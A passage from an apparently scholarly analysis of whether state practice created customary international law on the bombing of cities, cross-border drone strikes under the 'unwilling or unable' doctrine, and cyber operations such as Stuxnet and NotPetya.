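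The ban had not applied in the First World War either, because Germany, France and Russia were all outside it. It could not easily become custom, because the states with the most advanced aircraft had refused to join, and a ban with an expiry date is poor evidence that its supporters thought the law already required it.

The 1907 conference also made a smaller but lasting change to Article 25 of the Hague Regulations on land warfare. The article already banned attacks on undefended towns, and the delegates added "by whatever means" to cover attacks from the air. But they did not define "undefended". In land warfare the word meant a town that an army could enter without a fight, which made little sense for an airship whose crew did not intend to land. British officials hesitated to put anti-aircraft guns around London in the First World War, in case the guns made it a defended city that Germany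 could lawfully bomb.

A separate 1907 convention on naval bombardment based its rule on the nature of the target instead. Warships could fire on military works, arms depots and factories useful to the enemy's forces even in an undefended port, and their commanders were not responsible for unavoidable damage. Parks regards this as the customary rule for all bombardment at the time. If he is right, bombers could lawfully attack a munitions factory in any city, but it was still unclear how much of the city they could destroy along with it.

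### Early raids and the draft rules of 1923

On 1 November 1911, in the first bombing raid by aeroplane, the Italian pilot Giulio Gavotti dropped a few small bombs by hand on Ottoman positions near Tripoli, in what is now Libya. Italy was not a party to the 1907 declaration, and the Ottoman Empire had signed but not ratified it, so the declaration did not apply to the raid.

In the First World War, German airships and aeroplanes bombed British and French towns, and the Allies bombed German ones. Governments often called their raids reprisals. In June 1916, French aircraft attacked Karlsruhe in response to German raids on French towns. They hit a circus and killed 120 people, more than half of them children. In April 1917, British aircraft bombed Freiburg in response to German attacks on hospital ships. By calling these raids reprisals, governments conceded that they would otherwise be illegal,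 as Germany had done with its submarine zones.

British officials went further in private. After German bombers raided London on 7 July 1917, the War Cabinet asked for legal advice on retaliation. The lawyers replied that attackers did not have to limit their fire to fortifications, and that destroying buildings had always been a legitimate way to make a town surrender. They took this argument from the law of sieges, which held the defending commander responsible for civilians who remained inside the walls. Unlike besiegers, however, bomber crews had no army outside the town to accept a surrender.

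When the Allies considered trying German airmen after the war, the British Air Council advised against it. The council warned that the Germans' acts did not differ from those the Royal Air Force (RAF) had ordered against German towns. The British orders had included weakening civilian morale and, if possible, starting a fire that would "reduce to ashes the whole town". The council was concerned that British airmen might have to answer for the same conduct.

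Courts did sometimes apply the old rules of land warfare to aircraft. In 1927 a Greek-German arbitral tribunal found Germany liable for merchants' goods destroyed in a 1916 air raid on Salonica, because the attackers had not given the warning required by the Hague Regulations. Parks thinks the case has little value for the wider question, since the raid would have been lawful with a warning.

Six governments (Britain, the United States, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands) sent jurists to The Hague in December 1922 to write rules for air warfare. The draft they agreed on in February 1923 banned bombing "for the purpose of terrorizing the civilian population". It allowed aircraft to attack only military forces, military works and depots, important arms factories, and transport lines in military use. Away from the land fighting, it prohibited attacks on even these targets if hitting them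 required bombing civilians indiscriminately.

No state adopted the draft as a treaty. Parks argues that it deserved to fail. It made the attacker responsible for civilian deaths that earlier practice had treated as the defender's responsibility, and a government could have protected a factory by building it in a crowded district. Its list of permitted targets also left out steelworks, gasworks and oil installations, which both sides had bombed in the war. Rear Admiral W. L. Rodgers, a member of the American delegation, wrote that each delegation had mainly promoted its own national policies. Britain, for example, feared the growing French air force and wanted limits on long-range bombing.

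Still, several governments gave their own forces similar instructions. The German air force's 1936 directive absolutely forbade attacks on cities to terrorise civilians. Italy's 1938 law of war manual prohibited bombing solely to punish civilians, and the US Navy's 1941 instructions repeated the 1923 ban on terror bombing almost word for word. But the German directive also told crews to attack the population's will to resist, so its prohibition left them largely free to bomb cities that contained military targets.

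### Public promises, 1938–1940

By 1938 Japanese aircraft had bombed Chinese cities, and German and Italian aircraft had bombed Spanish ones. On 21 June that year the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, set out three principles in the House of Commons. The first was that "it is against international law to bomb civilians as such". The others required attackers to aim only at identifiable military objectives and to take reasonable care not to hit civilians nearby. The League of Nations adopted the principles in a non-binding resolution on 30 September.

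Chamberlain's statement is evidence of opinio juris, or legal conviction, but the evidence is weaker because the rule also suited Britain well. British bombers could not yet match Germany's. J. M. Spaight, an Air Ministry official and leading authority on air law, later wrote in a confidential history that policy rested on the belief that "the less bombing there was, the better for us".

On 1 September 1939, as Germany invaded Poland, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the warring governments to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed, each on condition that its enemies did the same.

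The RAF's instructions of 22 August 1939 were stricter than Chamberlain's speech. They stated that it was illegal to bomb a populated area in the hope of hitting a target inside it that the crew could not precisely locate. This came close to banning what Britain did later. On 16 October the chief of the air staff told commanders that German attacks in Poland had released them from the instructions, and that expediency now governed their actions. The instructions of June 1940 restored the principle that intentionally bombing civilians was illegal, but required only reasonable care to avoid "undue" loss of civilian life.

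### The bombing of German and Japanese cities

Area bombing means treating a whole district or city as the target instead of aiming at particular objectives within it. Britain adopted it largely because its crews could not find smaller targets at night. A government study in August 1941 found that only about one in three aircraft recorded as having attacked their target had come within five miles of it. In February 1942 the Air Ministry directed Bomber Command to focus on attacking civilian morale, particularly that of industrial workers.

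British and American bombers attacked Dresden in February 1945 and killed about 25,000 people. David Irving's 1963 book put the death toll at more than 135,000, and Parks found historians repeating that number long after Irving had reduced it to 25,000 in a 1966 letter to *The Times*.

The raid on Tokyo on the night of 9–10 March 1945 was far deadlier. American bombers flew low and dropped incendiaries on crowded districts of wooden buildings. The official count was 83,793 dead, but many historians put the number nearer 100,000.

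Over the whole war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that air attacks killed 500,000 civilians in Germany and 338,000 in Japan. Bombs, flying bombs, rockets and long-range guns killed 60,595 in Britain. All these totals depend partly on whether workers killed in arms factories counted as civilians.

### Did the practice create a permission?

The argument that customary law permitted the bombing of cities rests first on practice, since all the major air powers did it. The victors then held the largest war crimes trials in history and convicted no one for it. On this argument, governments would have prosecuted the bombing if they had thought it illegal, so their failure to do so shows that they accepted it as lawful. Sir Arthur Harris, who had led Bomber Command, went further in his memoirs, writing that there was "no international law at all" on the use of aircraft in war.

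Bombing was certainly a general practice among the states able to do it. Parks finds that the main belligerents differed in capability but not in their concern for civilian casualties. However, a permissive rule also requires states to claim a right to act as they do, and the wartime governments mostly avoided claiming a right to bomb civilians. British ministers told Parliament that the targets were military. When Harris asked the Air Ministry in 1943 to say openly that the aim was to destroy German cities and kill German workers, it refused. President Harry Truman described Hiroshima as a military base. In a minute of March 1945, Churchill wrote of bombing cities to increase terror "though under other pretexts".

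Governments that did not claim to be attacking a military target often called the attack a reprisal. The RAF relaxed its instructions, citing Germany's conduct in Poland, and added Berlin to its target list after German raids on London. Germany named its flying bombs and rockets "retaliation weapons". Under the Nicaragua test, both kinds of excuse confirm the rule against attacking civilians as such.

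They did little for the people who lived in the cities. A government that calls a whole industrial city a military objective keeps the rule but removes most of its effect, much as navies did when they treated nearly every enemy cargo ship as part of the war effort. Governments did believe they had a right to cause civilian deaths near a genuine target. Naval law had accepted unavoidable damage since at least 1907, and the British manual of military law, as amended in 1936, still described destroying private buildings by bombardment as a lawful way to encourage surrender. The practice therefore supports a permission to cause heavy incidental losses far better than a permission to attack civilians.

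The victors prosecuted nobody for aerial bombing, but Japan did. After an American raid on Tokyo and other cities in April 1942, Japan made it a capital offence for enemy airmen to attack civilians, tried eight captured crewmen and executed three. The US government condemned the executions and denied that the crews had deliberately attacked civilians, but it did not defend such attacks as lawful.

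The Nuremberg tribunal's charter covered "wanton destruction of cities, towns or villages", so the Allies could have brought charges over the conduct of the air war, but the indictment in the main trial contained none. Telford Taylor, who became chief counsel for the later American trials there, explained why in his final report of 1949. Germany had bombed Warsaw, Rotterdam, Belgrade and London first, he wrote, but the ruins of German and Japanese cities resulted from "deliberate policy", not reprisal. He concluded that bombing cities and factories had become "a recognized part of modern warfare as carried on by all nations".

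Taylor's report is the best evidence that the law permitted area bombing, because an American official wrote it in his official capacity and did not rely on the excuse of reprisal. But it also shows why the prosecutors' silence about bombing proves so little. Charging German airmen would have invited the defence to put Dresden and Tokyo in evidence. The British Air Council had given the same reason for caution after the First World War. Fear of embarrassment could explain why states did not prosecute bombing, just as convenience could explain why they used equidistance in the North Sea. The Dönitz judgment did not settle whether area bombing was legal, because nobody asked the judges to decide that question.

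The United Nations War Crimes Commission, through which the Allies screened accusations, did apply a legal standard. It routinely rejected cases of indiscriminate bombing if the town had contained military objectives. This suggests that the Allies thought the law still protected a town with no military value. It also suggests that a single barracks or arms factory could defeat a complaint about the bombing of the streets around it.

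Parks describes the result as a legal vacuum, though not a total one, because all nations accepted that indiscriminate bombardment was illegal. That description is fair, but the vacuum did not amount to permission. The *Lotus* presumption and the Martens clause both applied, and neither made area bombing an accepted right.

### The Shimoda case

In *Shimoda v. The State*, decided on 7 December 1963, the Tokyo District Court became the first court to examine the wartime bombing of Japan in detail. Ryuichi Shimoda and four other victims of the atomic bombs had sued the Japanese government in 1955, arguing that it owed them compensation because it had given up their claims against the United States in the 1951 peace treaty.

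The Tokyo judges applied the old rule about undefended towns to decide whether the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki were lawful. They defined a defended city as one that resisted an attempt by land forces to occupy it. No army was near either city, so both were undefended, and only military objectives inside them were lawful targets. Parks also defines an undefended town as one that is open to occupation, but he applies the term only to places near the land fighting and relies on the naval convention for targets elsewhere. The judges used the same definition to protect cities far from the front.

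The judges acknowledged that the 1923 draft was not a binding treaty, but treated it as an authoritative guide because jurists regarded its principles as consistent with custom. They also considered whether area bombing could be lawful where war industries were packed closely together, and found that this was not the case in the two cities. They concluded that dropping an atomic bomb on them was an illegal, indiscriminate bombardment. The plaintiffs still lost, because the court held that individuals could not claim damages under international law and that their claim had no basis in domestic law.

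The judgment is evidence against a permission, but it came from a single lower court, eighteen years after the events. The Japanese government had protested in August 1945 that the atomic bombing broke international law, but in this case its lawyers argued that the illegality was not clear, which weakens Japan's practice as evidence. The possible exception for concentrated war industry might also cover some of the incendiary raids, and the judges did not rule on the bombing of Tokyo.

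### How a prohibition formed

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 mainly protected people in enemy hands and did little to regulate bombing. That changed in the 1960s and 1970s, after newly independent states joined the debate and the American bombing of North Vietnam made it urgent. On 19 December 1968 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 2444. It affirmed that attacks on the civilian population as such are prohibited and that the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from people taking part in the fighting. The resolution could not create custom by itself, but in 1972 the US Defense Department's general counsel wrote that the United States regarded these principles as existing customary law. The admission was significant because the United States was fighting an air war at the time.

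Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, set out detailed rules. Article 48 makes the principle of distinction a treaty duty and extends it to property, so armed forces may direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 bans attacks on civilians, terror attacks and indiscriminate attacks. Its paragraph 5(a) bans area bombing that treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in a city as a single target. Paragraph 5(b) codifies the proportionality rule for attacks, and paragraph 6 bans reprisals against civilians, which had been the standard excuse since 1916.

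The negotiators adopted Article 51 by 77 votes to one, with sixteen abstentions. France voted against it because it thought the article would hamper a country defending itself against invasion. Parks objected that an American court would strike down the proportionality test as too vague. France joined the Protocol in 2001, but the United States never has. During the negotiations, the United States interpreted paragraph 5(a) rather than rejecting it, saying that objectives were "clearly separated" only if they were far enough apart for an attacker to strike them individually.

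In 2005 the ICRC published a study of customary humanitarian law, edited by Jean-Marie Henckaerts and Louise Doswald-Beck. Rule 13 restates the ban on area bombardment as custom that binds states in both international and internal wars. The study relied heavily on military manuals and official statements, including those of states outside the Protocol. The US government objected in 2006 that this method gave too much weight to what states had written and too little to what their forces did in operations. The objection has some force for any rule on bombing, since governments also issued instructions limiting bombing in 1939 that their forces later disregarded.

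States did not always comply in later wars. In the 1980s Iran and Iraq bombed each other's cities, and Parks reports that both appealed to the justice of their cause, which the modern rule does not accept as an exception. But the UN Security Council deplored the bombing of civilian centres in that war, whereas no comparable body had ruled on the raids of 1945. Prosecutors also began to bring cases, and in 2007 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, over rocket attacks on Zagreb that had hit civilians. Unlike the silence at Nuremberg, this conviction is direct evidence that indiscriminate bombardment is a crime. Together with the Protocol, the manuals and the American statement of 1972, it makes a strong case for a customary ban, although the ban's exact limits remain unsettled.

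### What precision weapons changed

The ban would have been very hard to obey in 1942. An air force that could not find a factory at night had to bomb the surrounding city, fly in daylight with heavier losses, or not attack. Laser-guided bombs began to change that choice. American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam for years with little lasting effect, then brought it down with guided bombs in May 1972. Guided weapons made up about eight per cent of the bombs and missiles that American-led forces used from the air against Iraq in 1991, and about two thirds in 2003.

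States wrote the rule in 1977, when most air forces still relied on unguided bombs, so greater accuracy did not produce it. Accuracy did make the rule easier to accept, especially for the rich states whose objections could have weakened it. It also partly answered an old complaint that limits on bombing let defenders shelter military targets among civilians. During the bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, placed targets in populated areas off limits, and the North Vietnamese responded by parking convoys and siting air defences there. An attacker with accurate weapons can strike some of those targets without destroying the neighbourhood, so a limit on area bombing now protects them less.

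Crozier predicted in 1899 that accurate bombing would spare people away from the target. This holds for a single bomb, but accuracy also lets an air force attack many more places. It can carry out hundreds of separate strikes on a city without breaching the ban on area bombing, provided each is aimed at one military objective. The remaining legal limit is proportionality, which leaves the commander to judge how many civilian deaths each target justifies.

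## Drone strikes: claims, protests and silence

Armed, uncrewed drones let an air force aim at a single person, where guided bombs had let it aim at a single building. An operator, often thousands of kilometres away, can watch a house or a car through the drone's cameras for hours before firing a missile. The United States has used drones since 2002 to kill members of armed groups in countries with which it was not at war, and other states later did the same. Lawyers argue far more about whether a state has the right to send a drone into such a country than about the drone itself.

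### A lawful weapon and a disputed use

Hardly any government argues that armed drones are inherently illegal. They fire much the same missiles as helicopters and crewed jets, and their operators can aim them just as well. Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions (an independent expert who reports to UN bodies), wrote in 2010 that a missile fired from a drone is no different from other commonly used weapons. His successor, Christof Heyns, took the same view in 2013. *International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies* (2022) quotes the military lawyer Michael Schmitt, who found "very few legal issues" unique to drones. All three were discussing drones with human operators, not weapons that choose their own targets.

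According to *The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones* (2016), a state that kills someone with a drone in another country must comply with human rights law, the law on the use of force and the law of armed conflict. Outside an armed conflict, human rights law allows a state to kill deliberately only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. The law of armed conflict allows more, but only if a conflict exists and the person attacked is a lawful target in it.

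A drone strike does not violate a state's sovereignty if that state's government consents, although human rights law and the law of armed conflict still apply. Without consent, the attacking state needs a justification under the UN Charter and normally relies on Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Most of the argument about custom concerns strikes without consent.

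### When silence counts

Few governments have said anything about most drone strikes, so the strikes' effect on customary law depends heavily on whether silence counts as acceptance. Under Conclusion 10(3) of the International Law Commission's 2018 text, a failure to react over time can count as acceptance only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

Both conditions are hard to apply to silence about drone strikes, as they are to silence about satellites and cyber operations. A government cannot respond to a strike it does not know about, and if the attacker admits the strike but gives no legal reason, there is no legal claim to answer. A government clearly has cause to react when a missile hits its territory or citizens, but one on another continent may have none unless the attacker claims a general right that some state could later invoke against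 it. While the Commission was drafting the rule, Portugal warned that it could burden states that lack the means to respond, and so widen the gap between rich and poor states.

### From secrecy to a public claim

On 3 November 2002 a CIA drone fired a missile at a car in Yemen. It killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, whom the United States suspected of helping to plan the bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole*, and five other men. Yemen had agreed to the strike, and its officials at first gave a cover story about explosives in the car. Then Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defense secretary, confirmed the operation on television.

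Sweden's foreign minister, Anna Lindh, called the strike a summary execution. Asma Jahangir, Alston's predecessor as rapporteur, called it a clear case of extrajudicial killing. The United States replied in 2003 that military operations against al-Qaeda fell under the law of armed conflict and were therefore outside Jahangir's remit. Yemen had consented to the strike, so it set no precedent for entering a country without its consent.

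The CIA's campaign in Pakistan, which began in 2004 and included more than 400 strikes, is harder to classify. For years American officials would neither confirm nor deny it, and Pakistan's army claimed the first strike as its own. According to a leaked 2008 American cable, Pakistan's prime minister told US diplomats that his government would protest the strikes in the National Assembly and then ignore them. But in 2012 Pakistan's parliament demanded an end to the strikes, and in 2013 the Peshawar High Court ruled them illegal. The strikes are not evidence of a right to act without consent if Pakistan secretly consented, and its public protests count against such a right if it did not. American secrecy also kept other states from knowing what legal claim to answer.

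That began to change on 25 March 2010, when Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the strikes in a speech to the American Society of International Law. He argued that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces, and could also use force in self-defence. He said the decision to target a particular person depended partly on the sovereignty of the other states involved and on their willingness and ability to suppress the threat. The speech was good evidence of opinio juris, but Koh did not name the countries or describe individual strikes.

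In May 2013 President Barack Obama issued guidance for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. It required a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, near certainty that no civilians would die, and an assessment that the local authorities could not or would not deal with the threat. The rule on civilians was stricter than the legal requirement of proportionality. But the administration presented its strictest limits as policy, so they are weak evidence that it thought the law required them. President Donald Trump replaced the guidance with looser rules in 2017.

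The clearest legal claim came with the air campaign against Islamic State in Syria. The United States wrote to the UN Security Council in September 2014 that states must be able to defend themselves when the government of the territory is "unwilling or unable" to stop terrorists from using it for attacks. Canada sent a similar letter in March 2015, and Australia did so that September. The claim covered crewed aircraft and cruise missiles as well as drones.

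### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

*Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, by Elena Chachko and Deeks, sets out the doctrine. A state that has suffered an armed attack by an armed group may use force in self-defence against the group on another state's territory, without that state's consent, if that state is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat itself. The American version also covers imminent attacks, according to the Lieber Institute's *Enduringly Unwilling and Unable* (2024). As in any self-defence, the force must be necessary and proportionate. Whom the defending state may kill there depends on other bodies of law.

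The main change is that the doctrine drops attribution, the legal test for treating an act as the act of a state. In the *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that an attack by irregular fighters triggers the right of self-defence only if a state sent them or was otherwise responsible for the attack. Supplying them with weapons was not enough. A government that failed to stop militants from using its territory could be in breach of its duties to its neighbours, but those neighbours could respond only with measures short of force. Under the doctrine, the same failure can expose the government's territory to air strikes.

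Supporters reply that the test is not a new exception. The legal scholar Noam Lubell argues that force in self-defence must always be a last resort, and that the test only adds a limit by requiring the state using force to consider first whether the local government could deal with the threat. His argument works if Article 51, which refers to an armed attack without specifying who must commit it, already allows self-defence against a group whose acts are not attributable to any state. Otherwise, the doctrine needs new custom to support it.

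Brunnée and Toope (2018), in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, accept that the test may help show what is necessary, but object to it as a legal standard. The attacking state decides for itself whether another government is unable to act, and nobody can readily check the decision. States have applied the test only to countries in the Global South. A weak government that wants to fight the militants faces foreign strikes whether or not it consents.

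The doctrine also lacks detail. Ashley Deeks, a former State Department lawyer, found that neither states nor scholars had said much about what the test required, and published *Unwilling or Unable* in 2012 to fill it in. States that rely on the test have rarely said, for example, how long the attacker must wait or whether it must ask for consent first. The Lieber Institute's article examined six interventions by states other than the United States and found that in five the practice pointed towards leaving once the local government could cope. The article concedes that so few cases could hardly establish a rule.

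### Counting the states

The number of states said to support the "unwilling or unable" test depends on what counts as support. In 2015 Opinio Juris' *The Absence of Practice Supporting the "Unwilling or Unable" Test* criticised Deeks for treating Jordan, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq as supporters because they had attacked Islamic State in Syria. A state that bombs an armed group may have another legal theory, or none that it wants to publish. Opinio Juris' *The Seemingly Inexorable March of "Unwilling or Unable" Through the Academy* (2015) points to Deeks' own admission, made before the American and British endorsements, that she had found no state clearly claiming to follow the test out of legal obligation.

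In October 2016 Chachko and Deeks published a survey that sorted states by their statements. They listed ten states as explicit supporters: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey and Israel. They counted Belgium, Iran and South Africa as implicit supporters and classed nine states as ambiguous. Cuba, Ecuador, Syria and Venezuela objected.

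Brunnée and Toope reviewed the same material and accepted only five supporters, one of them doubtful. They thought Germany and Belgium had made a narrower claim. Both countries had told the Security Council that Islamic State had taken Syrian territory that the government no longer effectively controlled, and had cited Resolution 2249, in which the Council called for action against the group. That argument would not cover a small cell hiding in a city that the government still controls. Russia had condemned American strikes in Syria, and the Czech government was unsure whether the test was part of custom.

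Britain was the doubtful case in Chachko and Deeks's survey. Prime Minister David Cameron had twice used the test in public statements in November 2015, but none of three British letters to the Security Council mentioned it. The survey counted Britain among the states that accepted the test because of Cameron's statements. In January 2017 the British attorney general said that a number of states accepted the test, and cited the survey as evidence.

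The Lieber Institute's 2024 article puts the number of states that recognise the doctrine as custom at about thirteen, the same as the combined number of explicit and implicit supporters in 2016. It names Brazil and Mexico as fierce opponents and describes most other states as silent. It also lists nine occasions before the Syrian campaign when states used some version of the argument against armed groups, beginning with Britain's burning of the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837. The list depends on judgement, since it includes the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan, for which Brunnée and Toope point out that Washington and London relied at the time on the Taliban's support for al-Qaeda.

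The largest group of objectors is easy to miss in such counts because it did not name the doctrine. In September 2016 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing states, declared that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". Brunnée and Toope give this considerable weight because of the number of states behind it. However, a general statement agreed at a summit is weaker evidence than a government's response to a particular strike, and some members had joined the campaign in Syria. Even so, it is very hard to argue that those 120 governments accepted the test by staying silent.

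### What the silence proves

In *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law*, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) found that scholars cite silence more often to support wider rights to use force than to oppose them. They conclude that no amount of silence has clear legal force by itself, that only certain qualified forms of silence may contribute to a legal effect, and that these forms should not be presumed lightly.

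The silence is partly administrative. Article 51 requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council, and the three scholars' catalogue contains more than 400 such reports up to 2018. But the UN apparently does not routinely tell its members about them. A government cannot react to a report it has never seen, and one that has seen it may still keep quiet because it depends on the attacker for aid or protection, or because it is glad to see the armed group weakened.

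Mexico has done more than any other state to break the silence, and it has an obvious interest in doing so because the doctrine might be used against it. In 2018 Trump wrote of Mexican soldiers who "were unable, or unwilling" to stop a caravan of migrants, wording that Just Security's *An Insider's View of the Life Cycle of Self-Defense Reports* describes as worryingly close to the legal doctrine. Mexico's working paper *Analysis of the application of Articles 2 (4) and 51* (2020) asked UN members to examine what precedent unanswered self-defense reports might set. On 24 February 2021 Mexico convened an informal meeting of the Security Council, open to all UN members, but it produced no common view. Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (2021) notes that a day later the United States bombed Iraqi militias in Syria, although nobody alleged that Syria directed or supported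 them.

In a 2025 legal position paper, Mexico stated that silence about the new reading of Article 51 neither amounts to acquiescence nor forms custom, because the Council's procedure had given states no real chance to react. This argument is strong for the older letters but weakens with time, because any foreign ministry that has followed Mexico's campaign now knows about the claim. That knowledge does not turn silence into consent, but it will make ignorance a less convincing explanation for silence in future.

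### How the weapon and the argument spread

In his 2010 report, Alston warned that other states would copy the American claims once they had armed drones. Agnès Callamard, a later rapporteur, reported in 2020 that about forty states had armed drones or were buying them. But many have used them only at home or in ordinary wars, which doesn't support a right to kill people in other countries.

Some states also adopted the argument. Israel had made the same argument about Lebanon since the 1970s, long before it had armed drones. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, and Britain reported the strike to the Security Council as self-defence. Turkey told the Council the same year that Syria was neither able nor willing to stop the threat from its territory. *Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals* describes how states have combined such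 claims with broad definitions of armed conflict, which let them avoid the stricter human rights rules on killing.

In January 2020, the United States extended the practice from members of armed groups to an official of a state when one of its drones killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani at Baghdad airport. Iraq protested that the strike violated its sovereignty. Callamard concluded that the killing was unlawful on the evidence the United States had given.

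An exchange between Iran and Pakistan shows that such imitation may prove little. In January 2024 Iran used missiles and drones to attack what it called a militant group in Pakistan. Pakistan condemned the violation of its sovereignty and two days later struck militants in Iran, using drones among other weapons. It complained that Iran had failed to act on its warnings. Iran condemned that strike. Each government claimed something close to the right it denied the other, and practice this contradictory carries little weight in forming a rule.

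Other states have tried to limit drone strikes without condemning all of them. In March 2014 the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution, proposed by Pakistan, that urged states to make sure their drone strikes complied with international law. The vote was 27 to six, with fourteen abstentions, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. The resolution did not specify what the law required, so it is better evidence of unease about drone strikes than of agreement that they are prohibited.

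### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 the United States destroyed a boat in the southern Caribbean and killed eleven people, whom it accused of smuggling drugs from Venezuela. Just Security's *unwilling or unable* archive describes the attack as a drone strike. The attack began a campaign in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that was still going on in December 2026. *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) also reports that 81 vessels were destroyed.

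The Trump administration told Congress in October 2025 that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, some of which it had designated as terrorist organisations. No government controls the high seas, so whether a host state is unwilling or unable to act is largely irrelevant there. It is harder to show that an armed attack has occurred. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had killed people with bombs and guns, but drug smuggling is a crime that navies and coastguards have normally dealt with by stopping boats and arresting crews. If trafficking counted as an armed attack, a state could claim self-defence against almost any deadly trade.

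Governments answered this claim more directly than they had answered most drone strikes. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, accused the United States of murder and said that one of the dead was a Colombian fisherman. At the UN, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil compared using lethal force outside armed conflict to execution without trial. France's foreign minister said in November 2025 that the operations violated international law. Britain reportedly stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected boats because it thought the strikes were illegal, but the government has not explained this step publicly, so it is poor evidence of Britain's legal view. The prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago welcomed the first strike and said that the US military should kill all traffickers "violently", but offered no legal argument.

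American secrecy about the victims also makes other governments' silence weaker evidence that they accept the strikes. After a strike on 30 November 2026 killed six people, the 73rd attack the US military had disclosed, the military gave no names, nationalities or precise location, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). A government that doesn't know whether its citizens were on board can object to the campaign in general, but it cannot easily protest their deaths.

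States have no customary right to kill suspected smugglers at sea. Seventy-three attacks by one state do not amount to a general practice, and several of the states nearest the attacks have called them unlawful.

### Which parts have become custom

The legal status of the drone itself is the most settled issue. States treat drones like other military aircraft, and the ordinary targeting rules apply. States needed no separate permission to use them, and no movement to ban remotely operated drones has gained much support.

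The idea that an armed group can itself commit an armed attack has also become much more widely accepted since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Brunnée and Toope. Some scholars still reject it, and the International Court of Justice has kept to its narrower reading. This is the part of the American claim most likely to have changed the law on force.

The "unwilling or unable" doctrine has not become custom. Its open supporters are too few and too alike, and some of them disagree about its terms. The states where the missiles land are specially affected, and Syria, Pakistan and Iraq have all protested against strikes on their territory. Their protests weaken any argument that the supporters' practice deserves extra weight because attacks by armed groups make them specially affected too. Brunnée and Toope also note that, in letters to the Security Council, states claim they "must"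 be able to defend themselves in this way, which is an argument about what the law should allow.

The lack of a specific permission did not make the use of nuclear weapons illegal. It matters much more for drone strikes on another state's territory, because the UN Charter already forbids force there and the attacker's conduct must fall within an exception. Unless Article 51 already covers such strikes, as Lubell's argument assumes, a state that fails to prove a new customary right remains bound by that prohibition.

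## Cyber operations: secret conduct and public statements

American officials eventually defended their drone strikes in public, which gave other states a legal claim to answer. Governments have seldom defended their cyber operations this way. They usually hide or deny that they have used code to spy on, disrupt or damage other computer systems and the machines those systems control. Many have still published general statements about how international law applies to cyber operations. Lawyers looking for customary law therefore have a growing body of legal opinion but very little acknowledged practice.

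### Why hidden operations count for little

Secret conduct contributes little to custom because other states cannot react to what they do not know about. The public need not know, though. The International Law Commission accepts, in its commentary on Conclusion 5, that confidential conduct may count once somebody reveals it. In principle, then, an operation could count if a government describes it to its allies or later admits it.

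Schmitt and Vihul (2014) explain in *The Nature of International Law Cyber Norms* that, in practice, little becomes known about cyber operations. The two lawyers were then running the project behind the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert restatement of the law on such operations. They write that outsiders often see only an operation's effects, and sometimes not even those. A victim that knows what happened may stay silent because a protest would reveal how well it can detect intruders.

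Denials are also poor evidence of whether the law prohibits or permits an operation. A state that denies an operation neither claims a right to conduct it nor offers the kind of excuse that confirms a rule under the Nicaragua test. It may think the operation was illegal, or it may only fear retaliation.

Governments also keep some of their legal views secret. In 2014 Admiral Michael Rogers, the nominee to head US Cyber Command, told the Senate that the American criteria for assessing events in cyberspace were classified. He expected other nations to apply their own definitions of a use of force. The same year, NATO's leaders said they would decide case by case whether a cyber attack triggered the alliance's promise of collective defence. A vague threshold makes it harder for opponents to predict when a state will respond, and it leaves the state freer to run its own operations.

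A few governments have disclosed cyber operations. *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities* (Schmitt, 2022) reports that in 2019 the head of Australia's signals intelligence agency described how his staff had cut off Islamic State commanders' communications during a battle some 11,000 kilometres away. Other states can treat that operation as state practice. But it took place in an armed conflict, against an armed group, so it is weak evidence of what states may do to each other in peacetime.

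### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet was a malicious program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed how fast the plant's centrifuges spun and probably destroyed about 1,000 of them before security researchers discovered it in 2010. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government took responsibility. Iran acknowledged some damage and blamed its enemies, but did not tell the UN Security Council that it had suffered an armed attack.

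Lawyers discussed Stuxnet more than governments did, but the *Tallinn Manual* experts could not agree whether it was serious enough to justify self-defence. Other states' silence does not settle whether it was legal. Schmitt and Vihul suggest that some governments may have thought the operation illegal but preferred it to an Israeli air strike on the same plant. They suspect that governments were similarly cautious after the Shamoon virus hit the computers of Saudi Arabia's national oil company in 2012. Many people blamed Iran, but governments played down the incident, perhaps because they feared the economic effects of discussing it.

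In June 2017 a program called NotPetya spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software and wiped computers around the world, including those of the shipping company Maersk. A former White House official put the damage at more than $10 billion. In February 2018 Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military, and several allies agreed. Russia denied it.

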